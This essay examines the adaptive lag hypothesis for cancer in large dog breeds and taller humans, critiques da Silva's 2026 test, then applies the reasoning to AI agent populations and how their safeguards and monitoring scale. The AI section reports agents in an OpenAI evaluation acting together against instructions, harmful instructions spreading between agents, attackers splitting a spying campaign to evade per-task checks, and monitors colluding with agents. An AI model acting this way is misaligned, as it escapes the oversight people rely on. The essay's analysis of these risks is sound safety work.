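A breed may also lack suitable variants. Nunney's 2020 paper, *Resolving Peto's paradox*, lists the available genetic variation as one of three limits on the evolution of suppression, along with its disadvantages and the size of its benefit. Modern breeds began with limited numbers of dogs, and their closed pedigrees prevent crossbreeding from introducing useful variants. If no dog in a breed carries a protective variant, even strong selection can't favor one until a new mutation produces it. The large inherited differences in deerhounds' osteosarcoma risk suggest that a lack of variants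 is not always the problem.

If selection has been acting slowly, older breeds should suppress cancer better than younger breeds of the same size. If breeders have never favoured suppression and natural selection is too weak, a breed's age should make little difference.

### The rise in human height

Human cancer suppression could lag behind body size only in the case of average height. Europeans grew about 10 cm taller on average during the twentieth century, which Green and colleagues think could have made cancer 10–15% more common. That increase took only about four generations. Even if a cancer-suppressing variant gave people 8% more children per copy, its frequency would rise only from 0.5% to 0.7% in that time.

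The true advantage would be far smaller, because most cancers develop after people have had their children. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 100 people die of cancer before they finish having children, and that each has half as many children as they otherwise would. Cancer then reduces the number of children born by 0.5%. If an extra 10 cm of height raises cancer risk by 14%, it increases that reduction by 0.07 percentage points. A gene variant that gave a 0.07% advantage per copy would need about 7,500 generations, or roughly 200,000 years, to spread from 1 in 200 copies of the gene to half of them.

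Selection this weak could still work in a large population. With an effective size of 10,000, the threshold is 0.005%, well below 0.07%. But people's diets, medical care and family sizes would change many times before such a variant became common, and any of those changes could alter its advantage.

As with dogs, the argument depends on how big the ancestors were. If people's distant ancestors were taller than Europeans in 1900, part of the recent increase only restored an earlier height, and people's cancer suppression may already have been suited to that height. Better nutrition and health can also make a population taller within a few generations without genetic change. Evolution might eventually reduce the extra cancer this caused, but the tallest people would still have a higher risk than the shortest.

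## Comparing ancient and modern dog breeds

Jack da Silva compared ancient and modern breeds of the same weight in *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis*, published in January 2026. It seems to be the only direct test of the hypothesis, and nobody appears to have published a reply. He found that ancient breeds live longer and have smaller litters than modern ones, as he had predicted. But he had figures on cancer deaths for only three ancient breeds, and better cancer suppression probably explains little of the difference in lifespan.

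### The earlier study of lifespans

The test grew out of a study of why large dogs die young, *Dog life spans and the evolution of aging* (Da Silva and Cross, 2023). The study found that large dogs have a higher risk of death throughout adult life and that cancer is the main cause. It covered 164 breeds, according to the University of Adelaide's *Why don't larger dogs live as long as smaller breeds?* (2023).

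The risk of death rises with age in every breed. Large dogs could die younger because their risk rises faster or because it is already higher when they reach adulthood. Da Silva and Cross favour a higher starting risk, perhaps caused by rapid growth in puppyhood, whereas Kraus thinks large dogs age faster. Faster ageing would cause earlier deaths from many diseases, so better cancer suppression would prevent only some of them.

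Da Silva and Cross used the disposable soma theory of ageing to explain the pattern. According to this theory, an animal has limited resources, so the more it uses for growth and reproduction, the less it has for repairing its body. They suggested that large breeds' cancer defences had not yet adjusted to their size. In the University of Adelaide statement, da Silva predicts that large breeds will eventually evolve better defences and live longer, but will have smaller litters. In his 2026 study, he looked for breeds in which this might already have happened.

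### How da Silva chose and compared the breeds

Da Silva classified breeds by their DNA instead of kennel club histories. For each breed, he averaged the share of modern European ancestry across ten dogs. He called the seven breeds with less than 20% ancient and the 104 with at least 90% modern. A higher cutoff for ancient breeds would have included some recently created ones, such as the eurasier. He dates the ancient breeds to more than 500 years ago and most modern European breeds to the last 200 years.

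He made three predictions about ancient and modern breeds of the same weight:

- Cancer causes a smaller share of deaths in ancient breeds.
- Ancient breeds live longer.
- Ancient breeds have smaller litters.

The prediction about litters depends on the assumption that suppressing cancer, by repairing DNA and destroying damaged cells, uses resources that a female could otherwise put into puppies. A breed that had adapted to a large body would therefore have fewer puppies but better protection against cancer.

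The modern breeds' lifespans and cancer shares came from the Finnish database, and most litter sizes came from the Norwegian Kennel Club. Da Silva also used a family tree of the breeds to allow for shared ancestry, but in that tree all the modern breeds split from a single ancestor 200 years ago, with no further branching among them.

In *Longevity of companion dog breeds*, McMillan, Bielby and colleagues (2024) estimated lifespans from the records of 584,734 British dogs and compared them with a more detailed family tree of 148 breeds. Lifespan scored 0.81 on a scale from 0 (related breeds are no more alike than other breeds) to 1 (lifespan follows the tree closely). Short-lived breeds were concentrated in a few branches, including one with mastiffs and bulldogs. Da Silva's modern breeds are therefore less independent than his calculation assumes, and his results are less precise than they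 look. His published statistics also imply that each comparison included only about 61 of the 104 modern breeds, presumably because the others lacked data.

### Longer lives and smaller litters

Ancient breeds lived 1.29 years longer than modern breeds of the same weight (95% confidence interval about 0.7 to 1.9 years). In both groups, each extra 10 kg shortened life by 0.87 years. Ancient breeds also had smaller litters. At 10 kg, the fitted averages were 4.3 puppies in ancient breeds and 5.1 in modern ones, and at 50 kg they were 6.9 and 7.9. A difference this large would occur by chance about once in 60 times.

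The table gives da Silva's figures for each ancient breed. The figures for modern breeds are approximate and come from his fitted lines, with the lifespan line placed so that the average difference is 1.29 years.

| Ancient breed | Weight | Lifespan in years | Modern breed of that weight | Puppies per litter | Modern breed of that weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basenji | 10 kg | 13.5 | 12.7 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
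| New Guinea singing dog | 12 kg | 15 | 12.6 | 4 | 5.3 |
| Dingo | 14 kg | 15 | 12.4 | 5 | 5.6 |
| Jindo | 18 kg | 14.5 | 12.1 | 6 | 6.1 |
| Chow chow | 26 kg | 10 | 11.4 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| Greenland sledge dog | 37 kg | 11 | 10.4 | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| Tibetan mastiff | 49 kg | 11 | 9.4 | 9 | 7.8 |

Something that benefits ancient breeds of every size would explain their longer lives better than a lag would. A lag affects only dogs that have outgrown their ancestors, so it should give ancient breeds their greatest advantage among large dogs. The advantage is instead largest in the singing dog, dingo and jindo, which weigh about half as much as a wolf or less, and da Silva himself found no sign that it changed with weight.

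The supposed trade-off between litter size and cancer protection does not hold for individual breeds either. The chow chow has the smallest litters for its weight, but it also has a shorter lifespan than a modern breed of the same size. The Tibetan mastiff is the only one of the seven breeds that is clearly heavier than a wolf, so it should have needed the most extra cancer suppression and had the largest reduction in litter size. Instead, its litters are larger than those of a modern breed of its weight.

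### Where the ancient breeds' figures come from

The modern breeds' lifespans are averages of recorded ages at death, but the ancient breeds' lifespans are midpoints of published ranges. In his table, Da Silva cites the American Kennel Club for four of the ancient breeds, a pet-food company for the Greenland sledge dog, a dog DNA-testing company for the singing dog and a book on Australian mammals for the dingo. But in his text he implies that the basenji, chow chow and Tibetan mastiff lifespans came from the Finnish database.

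A published range may describe how long a healthy dog can expect to live and leave out early deaths. If the midpoints are a year too high on average, most of the 1.29-year difference disappears. Da Silva considers the two kinds of figure comparable because the Finnish averages exclude accidental deaths and are corrected for dogs that were still alive. Those adjustments make the comparison fairer, but the midpoint of a range can still differ from the average lifespan.

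Dingoes and singing dogs live mainly in the wild, so da Silva used figures for captive animals. This was sensible because wild dogs die of hunger and injury. But keepers may look after these animals differently from pets, and the two breeds are close relatives with similar lifespans. Without them, the average advantage of the ancient breeds falls to about 0.8 years.

The Tibetan mastiff matters most for the argument, and the data on it are especially poor. Its litter size came from a pet-care company's website. *Giant dog breeds under primary veterinary care in the UK* includes only four deaths of Tibetan mastiffs, at a median age of 4.8 years. These deaths don't support the 11-year figure, but four are too few to show that it is wrong, particularly since the median excludes dogs still alive.

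### Cancer deaths in three breeds

In modern breeds, the share of deaths from cancer rose from 17% at 10 kg to 29% at 50 kg. In ancient breeds, the fitted line fell by about two-thirds over the same range. Da Silva based that line on only three breeds, the basenji, chow chow and Tibetan mastiff, because she had no cancer figures for other ancient breeds.

He calculates that a difference this large between the two slopes would occur by chance about once in 1,000 times. He acknowledges that this may seem surprising with so few ancient breeds, but says the analysis accounted for their number and their relationships.

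That reply is only partly convincing. Judging whether a slope could be due to chance requires knowing how far individual breeds tend to lie from the line. Three ancient breeds provide very little information about this, so the calculation relies mostly on the scatter among modern breeds. But ancient breeds may vary more, as their lifespans seem to. A line fitted to only three points leaves one degree of freedom for estimating the scatter, so a 95% confidence interval extends almost 13 standard errors either side of the estimate, instead of the usual two. Taken alone, the three breeds are compatible with a steep fall, no change or a rise.

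The Tibetan mastiff also had the smallest sample in the Finnish data, at 72 dogs, and Nunney notes that no other collection has confirmed its low cancer share. If the true share were 25%, a sample of 72 could easily produce a figure anywhere from 15% to 35%. The share would also be low if many of the mastiffs had died young of other causes, regardless of how well their bodies suppressed cancer.

Da Silva accepts that these data do not allow a firm conclusion about cancer and calls his support for the hypothesis tentative.

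### Could less cancer explain the longer lives?

Even complete suppression of cancer would be unlikely to add 1.29 years to the average life. The seven ancient breeds weigh 24 kg on average, and on da Silva's fitted line, cancer causes about 22% of deaths in modern breeds of that weight. If ancient breeds had no cancer at all, the dogs spared would have to live almost six years longer on average to raise the overall average by 1.29 years (1.29 ÷ 0.22). Cancer mostly kills middle-aged or old dogs, so many of them would soon have died of something else.

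The records may miss cancers in dogs whose owners gave old age as the cause of death. If cancer actually caused twice the recorded share of deaths, each dog spared cancer would need to live about three years longer. That is more believable, but the explanation still requires ancient breeds to have no cancer.

Cancer probably doesn't account for the whole difference in lifespan between large and small breeds, although Da Silva concludes that greater susceptibility to cancer and a lag in suppressing it can explain why large breeds die younger. A 50 kg modern breed lives about 3.5 years less than a 10 kg one, and cancer causes 29% of deaths in the larger breed. For cancer to account for the whole difference, each of those deaths would have to shorten a dog's life by about 12 years, but dogs of that size live only about nine years.

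### Other explanations

Ancient breeds might live longer because they are less inbred. Da Silva says there is no evidence for this, citing Nunney and Kraus. That claim is reasonable for cancer but not for lifespan, because more inbred breeds died younger in Nunney's data. *Lifespan of companion dogs seen in three independent primary care veterinary clinics* also links lower inbreeding in purebred dogs to longer life, and reports that breeds with a larger effective population size live longer.

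However, McMillan and colleagues found that purebred dogs had a slightly longer median lifespan than crossbreds (12.7 versus 12.0 years), although they did not match the two groups by size. Da Silva did not compare inbreeding between his ancient and modern breeds, so nobody knows whether it differed enough to matter.

His second answer is better. Inbreeding tends to reduce fertility, so less inbred breeds should have larger litters, but the ancient breeds have smaller ones. Lower inbreeding therefore can't explain both results. It could still explain the longer lives if the smaller litters had a separate cause.

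A wild dingo has to feed her puppies without human help, so natural selection may favour small litters. Owners of modern breeds can feed and sell extra puppies, so they may have preferred to breed from females that had larger litters.

Modern breeders have also exaggerated features that shorten life without causing cancer. Among the purebred dogs in McMillan's study, flat-faced breeds had a median lifespan of 11.2 years, compared with 12.8 for breeds with medium-length heads. This 1.6-year difference is larger than the one between ancient and modern breeds. Da Silva's comparison adjusted for weight but not for body shape, so unhealthy shapes could have lowered the average for modern breeds.

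Reproduction may also wear out the body. *High investment in reproduction is associated with reduced life span in dogs* (Bargas-Galarraga, Vilà and Gonzalez-Voyer, 2023) attributes differences in lifespan between breeds to a combination of size and reproduction. A breed with small litters might therefore live longer because it has more resources for its heart, kidneys and every other organ. Da Silva's theory also involves a trade-off between reproduction and repair, but he thinks cancer suppression matters most, and data on lifespan and litter size cannot show whether he is right about that.

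### Does suppression reduce growth or fertility?

The best evidence that tumour suppression can harm the body comes from the mice with extra *TP53* activity. Too much activity in this tumour suppressor gene may destroy cells that the body needs for growth, tissue renewal or reproduction. In one experiment that da Silva cites, extra *TP53* activity in the testes disrupted sperm development and killed some of the developing cells. In another, mutant mice showed signs of early ageing.

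These experiments show that better cancer suppression can have drawbacks, but they differ from what da Silva proposes for dogs. The mice resisted cancer but had shorter lives, whereas da Silva thinks better suppression lengthened the lives of ancient breeds. The changes to the mice were also cruder than those evolution might produce. For example, a dog could inherit a variant that makes damaged bone cells die more readily without affecting its ovaries.

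People with Laron syndrome are very short and appear to be protected from cancer. But small size should not accompany any protection found by comparing ancient and modern dog breeds of the same weight.

Da Silva's own data provide little evidence that suppressing cancer has a drawback in dogs. If suppression reduces litter size, breeds with small litters should have less cancer than other breeds of their weight. He found a slight tendency in that direction, but it could easily be due to chance. Breeds that lived longer for their weight did not have less cancer either. They had slightly more, although this could also be due to chance.

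### Data that could decide the question

The most useful data would be causes of death for additional ancient breeds, especially those heavier than a wolf. If cancer caused 29% of deaths in modern breeds weighing 50 kg and half that share in ancient breeds of the same weight, about 120 deaths with a known cause from each group would be enough to detect the difference about 80% of the time. The deaths would have to come from several breeds, because a single breed can have little cancer for reasons unrelated to how old the breed is.

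It would be better to compare cancer rates at each age than the share of deaths caused by cancer, because living longer raises that share. Under the multistage model with four driver mutations, living 12.9 years instead of 11.6 raises the lifetime risk of cancer by about 50%. Ancient breeds could therefore suppress cancer better than modern breeds even if both have the same share of cancer deaths, and the existing comparison would miss the difference.

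Researchers should also find out when each breed became large. Low European ancestry shows that a breed has a separate history, but not how long it has been its present size. A genetically ancient breed could still have grown much larger in the last century, in which case its cancer suppression would have had no more time to adapt than a modern breed's.

Laboratory tests could measure cancer suppression directly. Researchers could grow skin cells from large and small breeds, both ancient and modern, damage the DNA with radiation, and compare how well the cells repair it and how readily the badly damaged ones die. They could also count the mutations that build up each year in the dogs' tissues. If the adaptive lag hypothesis is right, cells from large ancient breeds should be better protected than cells from equally large modern breeds. If the cells perform equally well, the ancient breeds'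 longer lives probably have another cause, although tests on skin cells would not detect differences in the immune system.

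## What this suggests about AI agent populations that grow quickly

An AI agent is a running session of an AI model that carries out a task by itself, such as writing and testing code. A developer can start many copies of a model at once, so the number of agents can grow far faster than a body or a breed. The cancer research suggests caution, because safeguards that keep failures rare among a few agents may not keep them rare among many, and the number of agents may grow faster than people can improve the safeguards.

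Other authors have compared cancer with failures in groups of AI agents, but for different reasons. In *Norms at a Price*, Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) borrow the biologist Michael Levin's idea that cancer cells are no more selfish than healthy cells but have become less connected to the rest of the body. They argue that agents in a growing population similarly become less connected because they observe one another less. *Cancermorphic Computing Toward Multilevel Machine Intelligence* (2025) treats cancer as a failure of cells to work as a collective. A forum post, *thought cancer in autonomous swarms*, argues that a harmful "cancer" is likely to emerge in any group of agents that runs long enough. Applying the evidence on height and dog breeds to the number of agents is a separate inference.

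### How fast the number could grow

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once using the most capable current models, or about 1.9 billion using a cheaper model. The estimate relies on projected shipments of memory chips, so the real number will be lower if data centres open late or demand is weak.

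According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If agent capacity kept growing at that rate, it would increase a thousandfold in about four and a half years.

Use within a single company can grow much faster. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled their use of coding agents about every month. At that pace, use would grow about a thousandfold in ten months. But this figure measures the value of the usage at public prices, and some of the growth may come from longer tasks rather than more agents.

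### Why the same safeguards allow more failures

Suppose that each agent has a one in a million chance of a serious failure each day, and that agents fail independently. The chance of at least one failure among N agents on a given day is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N

| Number of agents | Expected failures per day | Chance of at least one failure that day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
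| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000,000 | 100 | Almost 100% |

A population of 1,000 agents has a failure about once in three years, while a million equally reliable agents have one a day on average. The number of agents, N, has the same role here as C, the number of cells at risk, in the multistage model.

To keep the expected number of failures constant through a thousandfold increase in agents, each agent's daily chance of failure must fall from one in a million to one in a billion. An extra safeguard would achieve this if it failed only once in 1,000 times and did so independently of the others. Developers could also improve the safeguards they already have. If a failure has to get past four equally good safeguards, each must let through about 1 in 32 to give the original rate. If each let through only 1 in 178, the rate would be one in a billion.

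The difficult condition to meet is that the new safeguard must fail independently of the old ones. If a tenth of the failures that get past the old safeguards have a cause that also defeats the new one, it reduces failures only about tenfold. A million agents would then have about a 10% chance of at least one failure each day, instead of the 0.1% expected if the safeguards failed independently.

How much this matters depends on how much harm one failure can do. Unlike a cancerous cell, an agent that deletes the wrong file may cause no trouble beyond its own task. For small, contained errors, failures per task is a better measure than total failures, and it stays the same as the population grows, because a million agents also do about 1,000 times as much work as 1,000 agents. The caution applies mainly to failures that spread or are so serious that even one is unacceptable.

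### How much of this the biology supports

The results for people and, less closely, for dogs support the claim that more units produce more failures when safeguards stay the same, although stronger growth signals could have a similar effect. The calculation for AI agents doesn't depend on this evidence, but the biology is a real example of multiplying the number of units and seeing what seems to be roughly the expected effect.

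Comparisons between species are more encouraging. Large species have far less cancer than their cell numbers predict, as Simons emphasises, which suggests that a system with vastly more units can still be safe if its safeguards are much better. However, species that grew large without improving their cancer suppression may have died out, so the surviving ones probably make that improvement look easier than it was.

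Biology gives much weaker support to the claim that safeguards lag behind growth. That claim relies on the adaptive lag hypothesis, which remains unproven, so cancer in dogs is a poor reason to expect AI safeguards to fall behind. How developers test their agents is more relevant.

### Are safeguards keeping up?

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warned that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. They also argued that if progress continues at its current rate, safety methods will have to scale about as fast as the AI systems, or faster.

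Tests of groups of AI agents were still rare in August 2026. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson found only two examples in the safety documents that developers publish with their models. One was a set of basic tests of Anthropic's Opus 5, and the other was a simulated business competition between agents. This suggests that testing has fallen behind the use of agents in groups, but does not show that serious failures have become more common.

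The same delay does more damage when growth is faster. If safeguards always suit the population of a year earlier, growth of 4.6-fold a year leads to 4.6 times as many failures as they were designed to allow. If the population doubled every month, a one-year delay would lead to 4,096 times as many.

### Adding safeguards before growth

Developers can add safeguards before they increase the number of agents, whereas natural selection can only act on cancers that already occur. Macmillan-Scott, Gavenčiak and colleagues propose building systems from agents with deliberately limited capabilities and resource budgets. Baum and colleagues recommend fixed constraints at the points where agents interact, such as shared interfaces and resource limits, because developers can check these without trusting each agent.

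Improvements can also reach existing agents much faster than a new gene variant can spread through a breed. Hammond and colleagues note that natural selection limits how quickly living things adapt, while developers can update an AI system's parameters or rewrite its software directly. But the agents' behaviour can change just as quickly, so old safeguards may no longer suit it.

It is harder to confirm that a safeguard is good enough. To be 95% confident that an agent fails no more than once in a million days, a developer would need about 3 million agent-days without a failure. With 1,000 agents, that would take about eight years. Confirming a rate of one failure in a billion days would take the same agents about 8,000 years.

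Developers can shorten this by provoking failures on purpose and counting how many a new safeguard misses. If it catches about 3,000 in a row, they can be 95% confident that it misses no more than 1 in 1,000. But this estimate applies only to failures like the ones they provoked. An unexpected kind of failure could get past both the new safeguard and the old ones.

Developers may also lack a strong enough incentive to prevent failures that mainly harm other people, much as natural selection does little to prevent cancer in old age. Hammond and colleagues expect private companies to do too little about many of these risks on their own, because the benefits of preventing them are shared. Unlike anything in the evolution of dogs, regulation could change those incentives before a disaster.

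### Copies of a model share its faults

The calculation above assumes that agents fail independently, but copies of one model have the same weaknesses. Hammond and colleagues point out that only a few well-funded companies can build the most advanced models, so many agents probably depend on a small number of similar ones. A fault in a model is more like an inherited mutation than a somatic one, because every copy has it.

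In the most extreme case, a million agents would either all work properly or all fail together. If they failed on one day in a million, the average would still be one agent failure a day, but almost 3,000 years would pass between mass failures on average. The chance of any failure on a given day would be 0.0001%, compared with 63% if the agents failed independently. Years without an incident would therefore be weak evidence that the agents were safe.

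Real populations fall between these extremes. Anderson thinks that when one copy of a model starts to misbehave in some situation, other copies in the same situation are likely to do so too. Many agents may work on the same codebase or read the same website, so one harmful feature there could affect all of them. He therefore recommends using a different model to monitor the agents, preferably one from a different family. Otherwise, the fault that makes an agent fail may also stop the monitor from noticing the failure.

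### Agents can influence one another

A somatic mutation passes only to a cell's descendants, but an agent can change the behaviour of other agents that are already running. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which one manipulated image could spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps needed grew with the logarithm of the number of agents. If each affected agent influenced one more at every step, reaching 1,000 agents would take about 10 steps and reaching a million about 20.

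Errors can also build up without an attack. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an early model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, the model answered factual questions about the articles. It got about 96% right at first but less than 60% by the eighth rewrite. Current models probably lose less information, but an error rate that is acceptable for one step can still lead to serious errors over many steps.

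*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, reports that about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation acted together against their instructions, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. METR puts the total number of agents OpenAI launched in the tens of thousands. Because the failure was coordinated, nobody could have predicted its size by multiplying one agent's failure rate by the number of agents.

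Anderson notes that this incident is only limited evidence about safeguards in normal use, because OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the evaluation. He also thinks the agents that joined in were probably already misbehaving to some extent, so the group may have influenced them less than one might infer from how many joined. He cites a 2026 study that found the spread of harmful ideas between agents easy to limit at present.

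A group of agents can cause harm when none of them seems to fail. Anderson describes hackers who divided a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate agents. Safeguards that checked each task separately did not detect the campaign. Cancer suppression has no close equivalent to this problem, because a cancer starts with a defective cell.

### Monitoring can grow with the population

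Developers can increase monitoring in proportion to the number of agents. With one AI monitor for every 100 agents, 1,000 agents need 10 monitors and a million need 10,000. Each agent then gets as much monitoring as before, at about the same cost per agent.

The number of people available to investigate alarms is harder to increase than the number of agents. If each agent sets off a false alarm on one day in 10,000, a population of 1,000 produces one every ten days. Each day, a million agents produce 100 false alarms and an average of one real failure. Using AI to sort the alarms would help only if the AI were reliable. METR's investigators had more than a thousand very long records to examine and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

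Monitors may also cooperate with the agents they are supposed to watch, and adding more monitors of the same kind would not solve this. Hammond and colleagues point out that many oversight methods depend on the monitor and the agent having different objectives, and that researchers have done little to test whether these methods still work when AI systems collude.

Interactions are harder to monitor than individual agents because the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of agents. A thousand agents can form about 500,000 pairs, and a million can form about 500 billion. If each agent can observe ten others, it sees 1% of the smaller population but only 0.001% of the larger one. Baum and colleagues expect agents to follow rules less reliably as each one sees a smaller share of the population, especially where agents interact most and observe one another least.

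Developers can avoid much of this growth by restricting which agents may communicate. If each of a million agents can contact only ten others, there are at most 5 million connections to monitor, and that number grows only in proportion to the population. But the restriction has to work in practice, and OpenAI's attempt to isolate its agents failed.
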